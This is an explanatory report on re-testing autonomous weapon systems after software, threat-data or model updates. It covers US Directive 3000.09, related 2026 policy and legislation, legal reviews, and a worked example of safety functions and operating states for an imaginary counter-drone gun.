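# Re-testing autonomous weapons after software changes

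## Software changes in fielded weapons and why they call for new tests

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Before such a weapon enters service, engineers and military units test one version of the software that selects targets, and officials use the results to decide whether to field it. The software continues to change afterwards, as programmers correct faults, analysts add the signals of newly observed enemy radars, and developers retrain the models that recognise targets. Re-testing means finding out how much of the old test evidence still holds for the new version, and running new tests where it does not. Its main purpose is to prevent unintended engagements, meaning the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack.

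### Who selects the target

Most of the vocabulary for autonomous weapons is American. The United States issued the first formal national policy on autonomous weapons in 2012, according to *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, a 2022 commentary from CSIS, a Washington think tank. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) sorts weapons by who selects the target. In 2026 the White House gave the department 90 days to review and update that text, as Just Security reported in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*.

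A semi-autonomous weapon engages only the individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Its software may still find, track and rank possible targets, time the shot and steer the weapon to the target. The Switchblade 600, made by the US company AeroVironment, is a loitering munition, a drone that circles until it dives on a target and explodes. Earlier versions could keep pursuing a chosen target after losing their data link, but an operator piloted them until the final dive.

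The Harpy, an Israeli drone from the early 1990s, counts as autonomous. In its autonomous mode, it circles over an area for up to nine hours, waiting for emissions that match an onboard library of enemy radar signals. It then homes in on the source and attacks without needing an operator's approval. None of this requires machine learning. The V2U, which Russia deployed in February 2025, can reportedly use AI to perceive, select and attack targets where radio control is impossible. Ukrainian intelligence called it autonomous, but that account comes from the side under attack, so it is uncertain how often the V2U picks its own targets.

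An operator-supervised weapon is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and stop an engagement. Such weapons have traditionally been used to defend against missile salvos that arrive too fast for a person to approve each shot. The US company Anduril has marketed a newer weapon, its Altius drone, as having an "operator on the loop", meaning the drone can run the whole mission while a person supervises. But Anduril's chief executive said in a 2023 interview that the operator still makes the final decision on whether to engage. That would make the Altius a semi-autonomous weapon in practice.

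The Altius matters for re-testing because a small update can turn it from a semi-autonomous weapon into an autonomous one if its request for the operator's consent is a setting or a few lines of code. Just Security raises a similar question about target groups. In its example, a brigade sends a swarm of drones against a particular formation of tanks that reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier, and the tanks scatter before the swarm arrives. The definitions leave unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for the tanks one by one. A routine update to the swarm's search behaviour could determine whether it does, without any commander having made that decision.

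### What each kind of test can show

Verification checks whether software meets its specification, and validation checks whether the specification suits the real use. Suppose the specification requires the weapon to abandon an attack once the target has been outside a marked area for two seconds. Verification can show that the weapon abandons the attack at two seconds, but validation is needed to discover that two seconds is too long when the road beyond the area is full of civilian traffic.

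Engineers run developmental tests while they are building the weapon, to find faults and check the design. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) recommends testing single parts on a bench, running large numbers of simulated missions, deliberately feeding in invalid inputs, and searching for the conditions under which performance suddenly changes. These tests are good for locating and explaining faults, but they are weaker evidence of how the weapon will perform in combat, because a simulation's results depend on how accurately it models the world, and good performance in ideal conditions can make a weapon look more capable than it is.

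Operational tests put the whole weapon in the hands of typical users under realistic conditions, including an opponent who uses countermeasures such as jamming and decoys. In the first full round, called the initial operational test, testers can learn things that bench tests can't show, such as whether an operator notices odd behaviour in time to stop it. Under the Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), a manual from the Pentagon's operational test office, testers also hold back data that the developers never see, so that nobody can tune a model to the test. The manual concentrates on supervised learning, in which a model learns from labelled examples, and leaves out reinforcement learning and generative AI until test procedures for them mature. That is a sizeable gap in 2026, and the office may also have less money to fill it,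 because the Pentagon's budget request for the year proposed cutting its funding by two-thirds, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026).

All of these tests cover only a sample of the conditions a weapon could face. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, weather, terrain, clutter, friendly forces and enemy actions combine into billions or trillions of possible conditions. Even if there were only a billion, a thousand trials would cover at most one in a million. Testers therefore assume that the weapon will behave in an untried condition much as it did in similar ones they tried, and that assumption depends on the software staying the same.

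### How the software changes after fielding

Armed forces publish little about how often they update particular weapons, so estimates of the frequency are rough and based mostly on how the update work is organised.

A bug fix corrects code that does not work as intended. The manufacturer's programmers usually write it after someone reports a fault worth fixing, and AI now does part of this work. A Pentagon instruction on "Accelerated Mission Software", in force since 8 September 2026, encourages AI-assisted programming across the department, not just for weapons (Harper, 2026, *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development*). Under the instruction, developers must treat AI-generated code as unverified input, and a human must review and approve any AI-generated change to safety-critical functions. If code becomes quicker to write, changes will probably arrive more often, but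 a live trial on a range still takes about as long as before.

Threat data are files that describe enemy signals and objects, and technicians can replace them without changing the program code. Adding one entry to the Harpy drone's radar library, for example, can make it attack a radar it would previously have flown past. Intelligence and electronic-warfare staff usually prepare these files, rather than programmers. They have reason to update them often, because the enemy can change its signals at any time.

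Many newer weapons also contain a learned component, software whose behaviour comes from training on data. According to CSIS, developers update it by training the model on a new and usually larger data set that better reflects current conditions. The pace of updates depends on how quickly they can collect and label the data. US policy requires a programme to show before fielding that its people can reprogram the weapon fast enough to correct unintended behaviour.

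In a few systems, the model may keep adjusting itself in service without a developer's involvement. The Department of Defense guidebook calls this dynamic learning and says it is not yet widespread. Its example is a vehicle that gets stuck on fallen branches and then avoids brown surfaces. People might barely notice the change until a mission required the vehicle to cross other brown terrain.

A new operating mode lets the weapon do something it could not do before, such as search again after it loses a target. It adds an operating state (a condition such as standby, search, track or hold fire) and new routes into and out of the existing states. Manufacturers usually build new modes at a military customer's request. They add modes less often than they fix bugs because a mode takes design work and may need fresh approval.

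The supplier of a third-party component, such as an operating system, a code library or the software inside a bought-in camera, decides when to update it. The weapon's maker may know little more than that version 4 has replaced version 3. The September 2026 instruction also encourages the reuse of software across the department, so replacing one component could affect many systems at once. Harper reports that, to keep track of AI, programmes must record the models, versions and significant datasets they use to generate or test software.

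Settings are the easiest thing to change. A maintainer or operator can alter the search area, or the confidence score at which the software accepts an object as a target, without a programmer, perhaps from one mission to the next. Lowering that score from 0.9 to 0.7 changes no code, but the weapon will then go after objects it would previously have ignored.

It is hard to tell from public evidence whether such changes often go wrong. According to the Arms Control Association, the Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the annual defence bill, completed in June 2026, would create a repository of system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Investigators could use it to count the incidents that followed an update if each entry named the software version.

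### Why old evidence lapses

Strictly speaking, test results apply only to the baseline that was tested, which is the exact approved version of the code, model, data and settings. A trivial change, such as a corrected spelling in a maintenance menu, doesn't justify repeating flight trials. But other changes can reduce the value of the old results much more than their size suggests.

A change to one part of a program can affect parts that look separate, because they share data, processor time and memory. Suppose engineers install a more accurate image classifier that needs 80 milliseconds per frame instead of 40. The tracking software, though unchanged, now works from positions that are 40 milliseconds older. For a target crossing at 100 metres per second, that is an error of four metres unless the tracker corrects for it. Small timing errors have cost lives, as when a Patriot battery in Saudi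 Arabia missed an incoming missile in 1991. The Department of Defense guidebook lists the same general risk for autonomous systems, that subsystems which perform well separately can fail when engineers join them, and adds that delays in data links make this harder to manage. The Department of Defense manual describes AI models' dependence on the rest of the system and on operating conditions as commonly high and difficult to anticipate.

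An engineer can identify which lines of hand-written code changed and trace what uses them, but retraining can change all of a model's numerical parameters at once. Its output for any image may then change, even if the image has nothing to do with the reason for the update. Even repeated training runs on the same inputs can produce different models, as the Department of Defense manual notes. A model can therefore improve on average and still produce negative flips, which are cases that the old version handled correctly and the new one gets wrong.

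Dynamic learning is even harder to test because the model keeps changing, so test results give only a snapshot of it. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, performance can drift away from what the mission needs, or new adaptations can replace nearly all of the original training, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Training for rare but important situations is especially vulnerable because everyday missions do not use it.

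Test results can also become outdated when the software stays the same. An enemy may build better decoys or move a radar to a new frequency, snow may cover ground that was green in every training image, or a neutral country's ships may start using a radar that resembles a hostile one. The Department of Defense counts jamming, spoofing, decoys and unanticipated battlefield situations among the causes of failure, alongside coding errors. Freezing the software therefore doesn't guarantee safety, and CSIS points out that failing to retrain a model quickly can reduce performance when the environment changes. Slow re-testing also leaves a known fault in the field while its correction is tested.

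### Two questions about every change

Testers have to find out whether a software change achieves its purpose and whether everything else in the weapon still works. These two questions need different tests, and a good result on one is little evidence of a good result on the other.

When developers retrain a classifier to ignore a new inflatable decoy tank, testers know what to look for to check that the change works. They photograph the decoy from many angles and in different weather, run the images through the new version, and count how often it still labels the decoy a tank. But the retraining may also have introduced other mistakes, such as overlooking real tanks under camouflage nets or labelling a fuel lorry a tank, and nobody has a list of all the possibilities. Regression tests, which repeat earlier tests after a change to see whether something that worked has stopped working, can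 catch only the kinds of mistake that somebody once thought to test for.

An update can even achieve its purpose by making the weapon worse at something else. A classifier that rarely labels anything a tank will reject most decoys, but it will also miss many real tanks. US policy does not accept extreme caution as a solution. The Department of Defense defines minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to acceptable levels while still meeting the mission, and states explicitly that this does not mean never engaging targets. Where only the enemy or the surroundings have changed, there is no update to check, so testers need only find out whether the existing weapon still works in the new conditions.

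## The rules that require re-testing

In the United States, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomy in weapons, requires changed weapons to be re-tested. The current version took effect in January 2023 and applies to the whole department, including the armed services. It covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons. The testing rules, in section 3, fill only one page, so much depends on how people interpret a few phrases.

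### What section 3 requires after a change

After a weapon's initial operational test, the directive requires "any further changes to the system" to go through appropriate verification, validation and testing to ensure that they have not degraded a critical safety feature. A critical safety feature, or safety function, is anything the weapon must do, or must never do, to avoid an unintended engagement. The directive does not define the term, so each programme has to draw up its own list.

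The rule sets no minimum size for a change. A one-line bug fix counts. On a plain reading, a new file of threat data also counts, because the weapon behaves differently once technicians load it. The word "appropriate" lets testers do much less for a small change than for a large one, but they still have to consider what the small change might have broken.

Suppose a loitering munition breaks off its attack whenever it loses sight of its target, and an update lets it search for the target again. Engineers would first test the software's safety functions, for example by checking that the weapon still holds fire when ordered and stays inside its marked area. They must use automated tools such as simulation whenever feasible. The tests must also identify any new operating states and other relevant changes.

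Each new or revised operating state then needs its own tests to show how the weapon behaves in it. In this example, the second search takes place under different conditions from the first. The weapon has less fuel, the target has probably moved, and other vehicles may be nearby, so testers would want to know how often the weapon resumes its attack on the wrong vehicle.

The update also changes the state transition matrix, a table showing which operating states can follow which, because the weapon can now go from tracking back to searching. Under section 3, a change to that table "may require" a new operational test of the whole weapon. Tests of single states can miss what happens when the weapon passes through several in a row. The updated munition could lose and regain targets several times and make its final attack long after the operator last looked at the area. The Pentagon's operational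 test office decides whether a new test is needed, and the directive gives no criterion for that decision.

Section 3 also requires the service that owns the weapon to monitor for changes in its design or operating environment that call for more testing. Without this requirement, a new enemy decoy or unfamiliar terrain would not trigger a re-test unless the software had also changed.

The rule on changes probably requires testing even when the operational test office has not ordered it, though a programme could read the phrase "as directed by" the office to mean otherwise. Section 3 applies whether or not the office oversees the weapon, and a separate paragraph makes the services responsible for testing any change after the initial operational test. But the office approves test plans only for major programmes and others under its oversight, so the service may end up judging its own work on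 a smaller weapon.

The directive treats a prototype as fielded once it is available for operational use, but the rule on changes applies only after an initial operational test, which a prototype may not have had. Its software could go through many versions before that test. Until then, the monitoring duty and the general requirement for rigorous testing would cover it, though neither requires a check after each change.

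### From a regression test to "best-available" means

The Department of Defense's first version of the directive, from 2012, was more specific about method. It required a regression test of the software after any change, using automated tools whenever feasible. The 2023 version requires tests that use "best-available DoD means and methods", and section 3 no longer mentions regression.

A team that ran the new software through fresh simulated missions without repeating the old tests would have broken the rule as worded in 2012, but could comply with the 2023 wording if the department had no better method.

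There are good reasons to allow this. For a learned component, the old tests cover only a tiny share of the possible inputs, and a large simulation may reveal more of the new mistakes. The standard can also rise as tools improve, without anyone rewriting the directive. But the standard can be low where the tools are poor. If the department's only simulator models infrared cameras badly, tests in that simulator may still count as the best available. The phrase also refers to the department's own means, so a programme could arguably ignore a better method that a university or manufacturer has developed.

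Other edits in the same passage gave officials more discretion. The 2012 version specifically required the test to identify changes in the state transition matrix, whereas the 2023 version requires it to identify "other relevant changes". New operating states used to need "integrated" testing, which combines the work of developmental and operational testers. They now need "appropriate and tailored" testing as the operational test office directs. But the 2023 version also added the monitoring duty, the collection of data after the initial operational test, and a test of whether developers can quickly reprogram the weapon's algorithms on new data.

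The purpose of the check has not changed, so anyone reviewing a re-test can still reasonably ask for a comparison with the old version. Results from the new version alone may show that the weapon is good enough, but testers can hardly show that the update has not degraded a safety function without knowing how well that function worked before.

### When a change also needs senior approval

Testing is separate from the senior review, in which three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development and again before fielding, unless an exemption applies. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's second-highest-ranking military officer, take part both times. The third reviewer is the under secretary for research before development and the under secretary for acquisition before fielding.

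Any change triggers testing, but a modified version of an approved weapon needs a new senior review only if its algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures differ so substantially from the original's that it falls outside the scope of the earlier approval. An approval for attacks on "armoured vehicles in open country" would therefore allow far fewer changes without a new review than an approval for attacks on "ground vehicles".

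On a plain reading, the rules would apply to some typical changes as follows.

| Change | Testing under section 3 | New senior review |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers fix a bug in the tracking code | Yes | Very unlikely |
| Analysts add a new signal for a type of radar the weapon may already attack | Yes | Probably not |
| Developers retrain a tank classifier to recognise lorries as targets too | Yes | Probably, if the approval covered only tanks |
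| Commanders want to use the same software in a city instead of a desert | Yes, if monitoring shows a need | Probably, if the approval did not cover cities |
| An update lets a semi-autonomous drone choose its own targets | Yes | Yes, unless another exemption applies |

The directive does not define "substantially". The service responsible for the weapon makes the first judgement, because it has to submit the weapon for review. It can ask a working group of Pentagon officials for advice. The department requires a written record when a programme decides that a weapon is exempt from senior review, but the directive has no matching requirement for deciding that an update falls within an earlier approval.

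A programme would be wise to write down its reasons anyway, because small updates add up. Ten retrainings might each change the weapon only slightly, but together they could produce one very different from the weapon the officials approved. Under the directive, the comparison is with the approved weapon, so checking each update only against the previous version would be a mistake.

### How the rules apply to retrained models

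Both rules are awkward to apply to retraining. In its 2022 commentary, written while the department was revising the 2012 text, CSIS asked whether retraining a model is a big enough change to send the weapon back through the process. The 2023 version settles the question for testing, since a retrained model is plainly a change to the system. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, gives machine learning as its example of a change that requires new tests.

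The directive is less clear about when retraining requires a new senior review. It refers to a substantial difference in "system algorithms" but does not define an algorithm. Retraining changes a network's numerical parameters but not its structure or training method, so a developer could argue that the algorithm is the same. But those parameters determine which objects the weapon attacks, and a retrained model can behave as differently as a rewritten program. It therefore makes more sense to judge the difference by the weapon's behaviour.

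A review by three senior officials after every retraining would be slow, and CSIS was right that slow retraining is a problem when conditions change. But if the review were never repeated, a weapon's behaviour could change greatly without any senior official checking it. A workable compromise would be for the officials to approve limits in advance, such as a list of permitted targets and maximum error rates, and review the weapon again only when test results fall outside them. The directive seems to allow this, because it emphasises the scope of the earlier approval, but it does not require officials to write such limits down.

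The state transition matrix raises a similar difficulty. The directive defines it as characterising the weapon's "ability" to move from one operating state to another, which could cover only which moves are possible or also how likely each move is. If it covers likelihood, almost any retraining of a classifier will change the matrix. If it covers only possible moves, retraining leaves the matrix unchanged, because the weapon could already go from searching to tracking. Even a drastic retraining might then never raise the question of a whole-weapon test through a change to the matrix.

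The operational test office's 2024 manual on AI-enabled and autonomous systems (5000.101) warns that repeated training runs can differ, so using the same training recipe is not enough to justify reusing old test results. The manual also says that models depend on the rest of the system, which is a reason to test a retrained model inside the weapon as well as on its own.

### Exemptions and waivers

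Some weapons need no senior review. Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt if they have no autonomous mode. Operator-supervised weapons are exempt if they engage only objects, not people, and defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people aboard, against sudden or massed attacks. In 2023 the department added operator-supervised weapons that protect deployed drones and other uncrewed vehicles, again only if they engage objects. Weapons that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as some forms of electronic attack, against objects are also exempt.

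Exempt systems must still be tested. A change to a ship's missile-defence software, for example, needs tests under section 3 even though no under secretary reviews it.

An update can also end a weapon's exemption. The 2012 version barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from choosing new targets on their own when communications fail. The 2023 version omits that sentence, but it exempts a semi-autonomous weapon only if the weapon has no mode in which it is meant to work autonomously. An update that let a drone pick a target after losing its data link would create such a mode, even if the developers described it as a reliability improvement. Commanders in the field also may not modify a weapon to operate outside an exemption without specific approval.

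In cases of urgent military need, the Deputy Secretary of Defense can waive the senior review. The waiver clause covers the paragraph that requires the review and section 4, which contains the review procedure. It does not mention section 3, so a weapon with a waiver must still be tested after each change. However, the three officials may not have confirmed before fielding that any testing took place.

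The 2012 version expressly barred officials from waiving the legal review that is part of the senior review. The waiver clause in the 2023 version omits that restriction. A separate paragraph still requires the services to conduct legal reviews, and the waiver clause does not cover that paragraph. The requirement therefore still seems to apply, but restoring the old wording would remove the doubt.

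The defence act for 2026 requires the department to notify the congressional defence committees of any waiver under the directive. According to the Emerging Technology Observatory, the notice is due within 30 days and must give the reason for the waiver, its expected duration and a description of the weapon. The notice may include a classified annex, so the public may learn little from it.

### The 2026 order to rewrite the directive

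President Trump signed *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) on 5 June. It ordered the department to issue an updated directive within 90 days and review it every year thereafter. Annual reviews would be a big change for a policy that previously went ten years between full revisions.

The memorandum contains no instruction about section 3. Among its general policies, the one on removing unnecessary barriers to the rapid deployment of AI could support a looser version, and the one on rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification could support a stricter one. Whoever drafts the update will have to decide whether testing the whole weapon after a software change is an unnecessary barrier or part of rigorous testing.

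The memorandum requires national security agencies to ensure, through contracts or other means, that no company can materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. This would help when a supplier replaces a component without explaining what changed, since testers can't check an update they don't know about. However, the word "materially" leaves the supplier some room to decide which changes to report.

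The memorandum also required defence and intelligence officials to submit standard test methods for AI within 120 days (by 3 October). These had to include methods for the "sustainment" of high-security systems, meaning their upkeep in service. White House officials and the National Cyber Director would review the methods before any publication. The memorandum called for plans for an AI test range, if Congress provides the money.

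Ruben Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in a letter that a rapid update to the directive could endanger US troops and allies. He asked what would reduce the risk if the update accelerated fielding, shortened testing or limited human judgement over the use of force. His office published six questions, with answers due by 26 June. They included how the new directive would prevent friendly fire and whether the department had considered that an enemy might deliberately cause or exploit an accident to undermine American access to foreign bases and airspace.

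Officials were already hurrying to meet the deadline by mid-June, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). A fast rewrite need not weaken testing, and the memorandum gives the drafters grounds to strengthen it. But Gallego's concern about haste is reasonable, because small edits to section 3 can matter a lot. In 2023, replacing a few words removed the mandatory regression test.

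The Pentagon's directive allows weapons that select and engage targets without further action by an operator. The Congressional Research Service explains that the required human judgement can consist of deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon. Testers therefore can't assume that an operator will be there to catch a mistake introduced by an update. The department was less precise in a statement that appears in NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, where it maintained that under the directive a human operator has always been in the loop.

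The 90 days ran out on 3 September 2026. By early December there was no public report that the department had issued the update, so the 2023 text of section 3 was apparently still in force. The department could have changed the directive without publicity, because a 2023 law requires it to notify the defence committees of any change within 30 days, as the Congressional Research Service notes, but not to announce the change publicly. A programme planning a re-test should confirm which version applies before it settles the test plan.

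### What Congress may add

Besides the proposed repository of failures and near misses, the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the 2027 defence bill contains a provision on autonomous weapons from Senator Mark Kelly. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, describe its aim as keeping humans in authority over lethal force. The provision could affect which updates are lawful, such as one that removes a request for the operator's consent, but it would not determine how much testing an ordinary update needs.

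Senator Adam Schiff proposed more direct rules in the U.S. Senate's *S. 4697* (2026), a separate bill on design and safety requirements for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. He introduced it on 8 June, and the Senate referred it to the same committee. Requirements set in law would be harder to loosen than those in a directive, which the department can rewrite on its own, but Congress would have to pass a new law to correct a badly worded test.

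The House Armed Services Committee's version would direct the Pentagon to extend Directive 3000.09 to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, told the magazine this would be a "big change". The directive currently covers only software that is part of a weapon system. If a program at headquarters only draws up lists of targets, its developers can update it without triggering section 3, even if the update puts the wrong buildings on the list.

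CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for closing that gap by treating the software that combines sensor feeds, selects targets and decides when to strike as a weapon system in its own right. The case is strong where a weapon attacks whatever the software has selected, because a faulty update then has the same effect wherever the software runs. This change would also bring far more software under the re-test rule, including programs that developers update much more often than they update a missile. Section 3 would then need a better way to sort trivial changes from serious ones.

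The 2026 defence act, which is already in force, includes a standard assessment framework for AI models the department currently uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI. This could give testers a common way to compare versions, though the framework covers military AI in general. The 2027 bill had not become law by early December 2026, when The Washington Sun reported that Congress was still considering whether to add controls on AI chip exports to it.

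### Legal reviews of modified weapons

A weapon that passes its tests can still be unlawful to use. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The article does not mention modifications, but the International Committee of the Red Cross, in its 2006 guide to these reviews, includes existing weapons whose function has changed and weapons modified after passing a review.

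The United States has not ratified the protocol but conducts legal reviews under its own policy. The 2012 directive required these reviews for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons but did not mention later changes. The 2023 version requires a legal review of an intended "modification". It sets no minimum size for a modification, although a full legal opinion on every trivial change, such as a corrected typing error, would make little sense.

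A better criterion is whether the update changes a fact on which the earlier legal opinion relied. Suppose lawyers approved a weapon because trials in open desert showed that it rarely mistook a civilian lorry for a military one. If developers retrain the classifier and it now makes that mistake three times as often, the opinion no longer has a sound basis, even though the list of permitted targets is the same. A change to the radio software that leaves targeting alone would probably not affect the opinion. The criterion works best when lawyers list the facts they relied on, because engineers can then check each update against the list. The re-test should usually come before lawyers decide whether the opinion still holds, since its results show whether any of those facts have changed.

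*Winning by the Rules* (Wood and Hamilton, 2026) starts from the problem that battlefield technology changes faster than militaries do. Frequent updates make that problem worse, because a review that takes months may cover a version no longer in use. Lawyers could keep up by approving a range of expected changes in advance, as senior officials could, and reviewing any update that goes beyond it. But that only works if somebody tests every version and reports any that fall outside the range.

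The United Kingdom is a party to the protocol, so Article 36 binds it directly. Its Ministry of Defence also has JSP 936, a 2024 directive on dependable AI that covers military AI generally, including AI in weapons. JSP 936 requires teams to keep systems dependable throughout their life, including after delivery. That broad approach suits retrained models well. The American directive is narrower but gives testers more specific guidance on what to look for after a change, because it names new operating states and new transitions between them.

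### The UN talks

International negotiations have produced little that a tester could apply to an update. Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under a UN treaty, the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. In 2019 its members endorsed guiding principles that call for legal reviews of new weapons and for risk assessment during design, development, testing and deployment. The principles contain no specific rule about re-testing a weapon after its software changes.

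Castellanos-Jankiewicz (2026) reported in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* that the convention's members were due to meet in Geneva in the week of 16 November 2026 to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. So at that point, no treaty on these weapons could oblige a state to re-test them. Decisions under the convention require consensus, so a few governments can block a strict rule. About 30 countries have called for a ban, according to the Congressional Research Service, but the US government does not support one.

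Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that existing law governs human decisions and does not cover weapons that work as black boxes and adapt in real time. But real-time adaptation is still uncommon. Developers more often change a model between missions, and existing legal reviews could cover those changes if states consistently reviewed modified weapons. A treaty would be most useful if it required these reviews after significant updates, including for countries that have not ratified the protocol.

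The closest international counterpart to section 3 is a political declaration on using AI and autonomy responsibly in the military, which the US State Department published outside the UN in November 2023. According to the Congressional Research Service, 58 states had endorsed it a year later. For military AI that learns or updates continuously, the declaration calls on states to ensure that critical safety features have not been degraded, which is nearly the wording of the American directive. But the declaration is voluntary, and its example of how to do this is monitoring, so a state could follow it without testing an update before releasing it.

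## Listing the safety functions and tracing what a change affects

A programme has to list its safety functions before it can check them after an update. Suppose an army is listing them for a gun that defends a base against drones. The gun's radar finds drones, its software decides which ones to shoot down, and an operator at a console can stop it. The gun and its figures are imaginary, but the method would be much the same for a real weapon.

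### Writing down what must survive an update

Most of the list follows from the policy part of the directive. The Department of Defense requires a weapon to complete each engagement within the time and area that its commander and operator intended, or else to break off or ask the operator before continuing. The display must accurately show operators the weapon's status and make clear which actions are theirs. Operators also need clear procedures for switching functions on and off, and the design must account for risks to "non-targets". The policy does not prescribe what a weapon should do when it loses contact with its operator, so the team has to decide that itself.

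A testable statement names a situation, what the weapon must do in it, and a measurable limit. "The gun responds promptly to a hold-fire order" is not testable, because two honest testers could disagree about whether half a second is prompt. The list for the gun might look like this.

| Safety function | Testable statement | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Area limit | The gun never fires outside the sector that the operator has marked | No round outside the sector in any run |
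| Time limit | The gun stops searching when its authorised period ends | In standby within 1 second, every run |
| Hold fire | The gun stops firing when the operator presses stop | Last round within 0.3 seconds, every run |
| Abort | The gun ends an engagement if the target leaves the sector or the radar loses it | Last round within 0.5 seconds, every run |
| Lost communications | The gun goes to hold fire if its link to the console fails | Within 1 second, every run |
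| Friendly and civilian objects | The gun does not select a friendly drone or a civilian aircraft | At most 1 in 1,000 friendly drones, and no civilian aircraft |
| Truthful display | The console shows the gun's real operating state and real target | Never wrong for more than 0.2 seconds |

Most of these functions depend on ordinary program logic, so a single failure means something is broken. But telling a friendly drone from a hostile one depends on a learned component that will sometimes be wrong, so the team has to set a tolerable error rate. The directive gives no figure and lists minimum thresholds of risk and reliability among the department's research priorities, so each programme has to justify its own error rate.

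The team should also record how well the original version performed on each line. If the gun used to stop within 0.15 seconds and now takes 0.25, it still passes, but the function has degraded, which matters under section 3. The team can settle that conflict beforehand by writing down how much degradation it will tolerate.

### Grading the software by control and harm

The Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), a standard better known as MIL-STD-882E, gives engineers a way to sort out which parts of the software deserve much closer scrutiny than others. Engineers usually rate a risk by combining how bad an accident would be with how likely it is. For software, the standard replaces likelihood with the degree of control that the software has over dangerous hardware, because past data are a poor guide to how often a newly written function will fail.

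Harm is catastrophic if it could include a death or a loss of at least $10 million. It is critical if it could include a permanent partial disability or a loss of at least $1 million. Less severe harm is marginal or negligible. The standard combines harm and control into a grade from 1 to 5.

| What the software controls | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous hardware, with no safe way to step in | 1 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
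| Dangerous hardware, with time for an independent safeguard to step in, or a display on which an operator must act at once | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| Commands that someone or something else must complete, with several independent safeguards | 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Information that helps an operator decide, where no accident follows if the operator does nothing | 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Nothing that affects safety | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

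For grade 1, the team must analyse the requirements, architecture, design and code, and run in-depth safety tests. For grade 2, the team can skip the code analysis, and for grade 3, the design analysis as well. Grade 4 requires only safety-specific tests, and grade 5 requires none. If a team skips the work for grade 1, it must record the risk as high, and the programme manager must either pay for the work or seek formal acceptance of the risk.

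The gun's firing software is grade 1 because it could kill someone and the operator has time to step in. The console display gets the same grade because the operator relies on it to stop a wrong engagement within seconds. On this scale, even a new screen layout needs as much scrutiny as a change to the firing code.

An update can also raise a grade. Shooting down a friendly drone worth $2 million would be critical harm, so the firing software is grade 2 for that hazard as long as the operator has time to stop the gun. If an update removed that time, the grade would rise to 1, and the team would also have to analyse the code.

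An appendix to the standard suggests judging the risk of a known fault by counting the independent safeguards that remain between it and a catastrophic or critical accident. The risk is high with none left, serious with one, medium with two and low with three. Suppose the gun's software misclassifies a helicopter as a drone. The operator can still stop the gun, and a steel block keeps the barrel from pointing at the flight path, so the risk is medium. If the operator could no longer stop the gun, the same error would be a serious risk, even if the classifier were no worse than before.

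The grade determines how thoroughly the team must check the software, but not how many tests to run or what a good result would be. *Leveraging ISO 26262-2018 to Support MIL-STD-882E Compliance* (2025) similarly criticizes the standard for defining few specific measures for each level of risk, and proposes borrowing from a car-safety standard. The Joint Services – Software Safety Authorities' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (2018) offers military teams more detailed guidance. Teams should also check which edition of the standard applies. The Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023) is an amended version of the 2012 text, and a 2024 presentation by the Joint System Safety Standards Working Group listed revising the standard, cancelling it, and adopting a non-government one as options.

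### The gun's seven operating states

In standby, the gun has power but is not scanning. In search, its radar scans the sky. In track, it follows one object while the software assesses whether the object is a hostile drone. If so, the gun enters countdown, in which it shows the operator the target and waits five seconds. It then moves to fire unless the operator objects. In hold fire, it cannot shoot until the operator releases it. In fault, it has detected an internal failure and locked itself.

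In the state transition matrix, the rows list the states the gun is leaving and the columns list the states it is entering. "Yes" marks a permitted transition and "**NO**" marks a forbidden one.

| From ↓ to → | Standby | Search | Track | Countdown | Fire | Hold fire | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standby | yes | yes | **NO** | **NO** | **NO** | yes | yes |
| Search | yes | yes | yes | **NO** | **NO** | yes | yes |
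| Track | yes | yes | yes | yes | **NO** | yes | yes |
| Countdown | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Fire | yes | yes | **NO** | **NO** | yes | yes | yes |
| Hold fire | yes | yes | **NO** | **NO** | **NO** | yes | yes |
| Fault | yes | **NO** | **NO** | **NO** | **NO** | **NO** | yes |

Sixteen of the 49 cells are forbidden. The "fire" column matters most because it has only two permitted entries. The gun can start firing after a countdown, or it can keep firing at its current target. It has to search, track and count down again before it can shoot at anything else.

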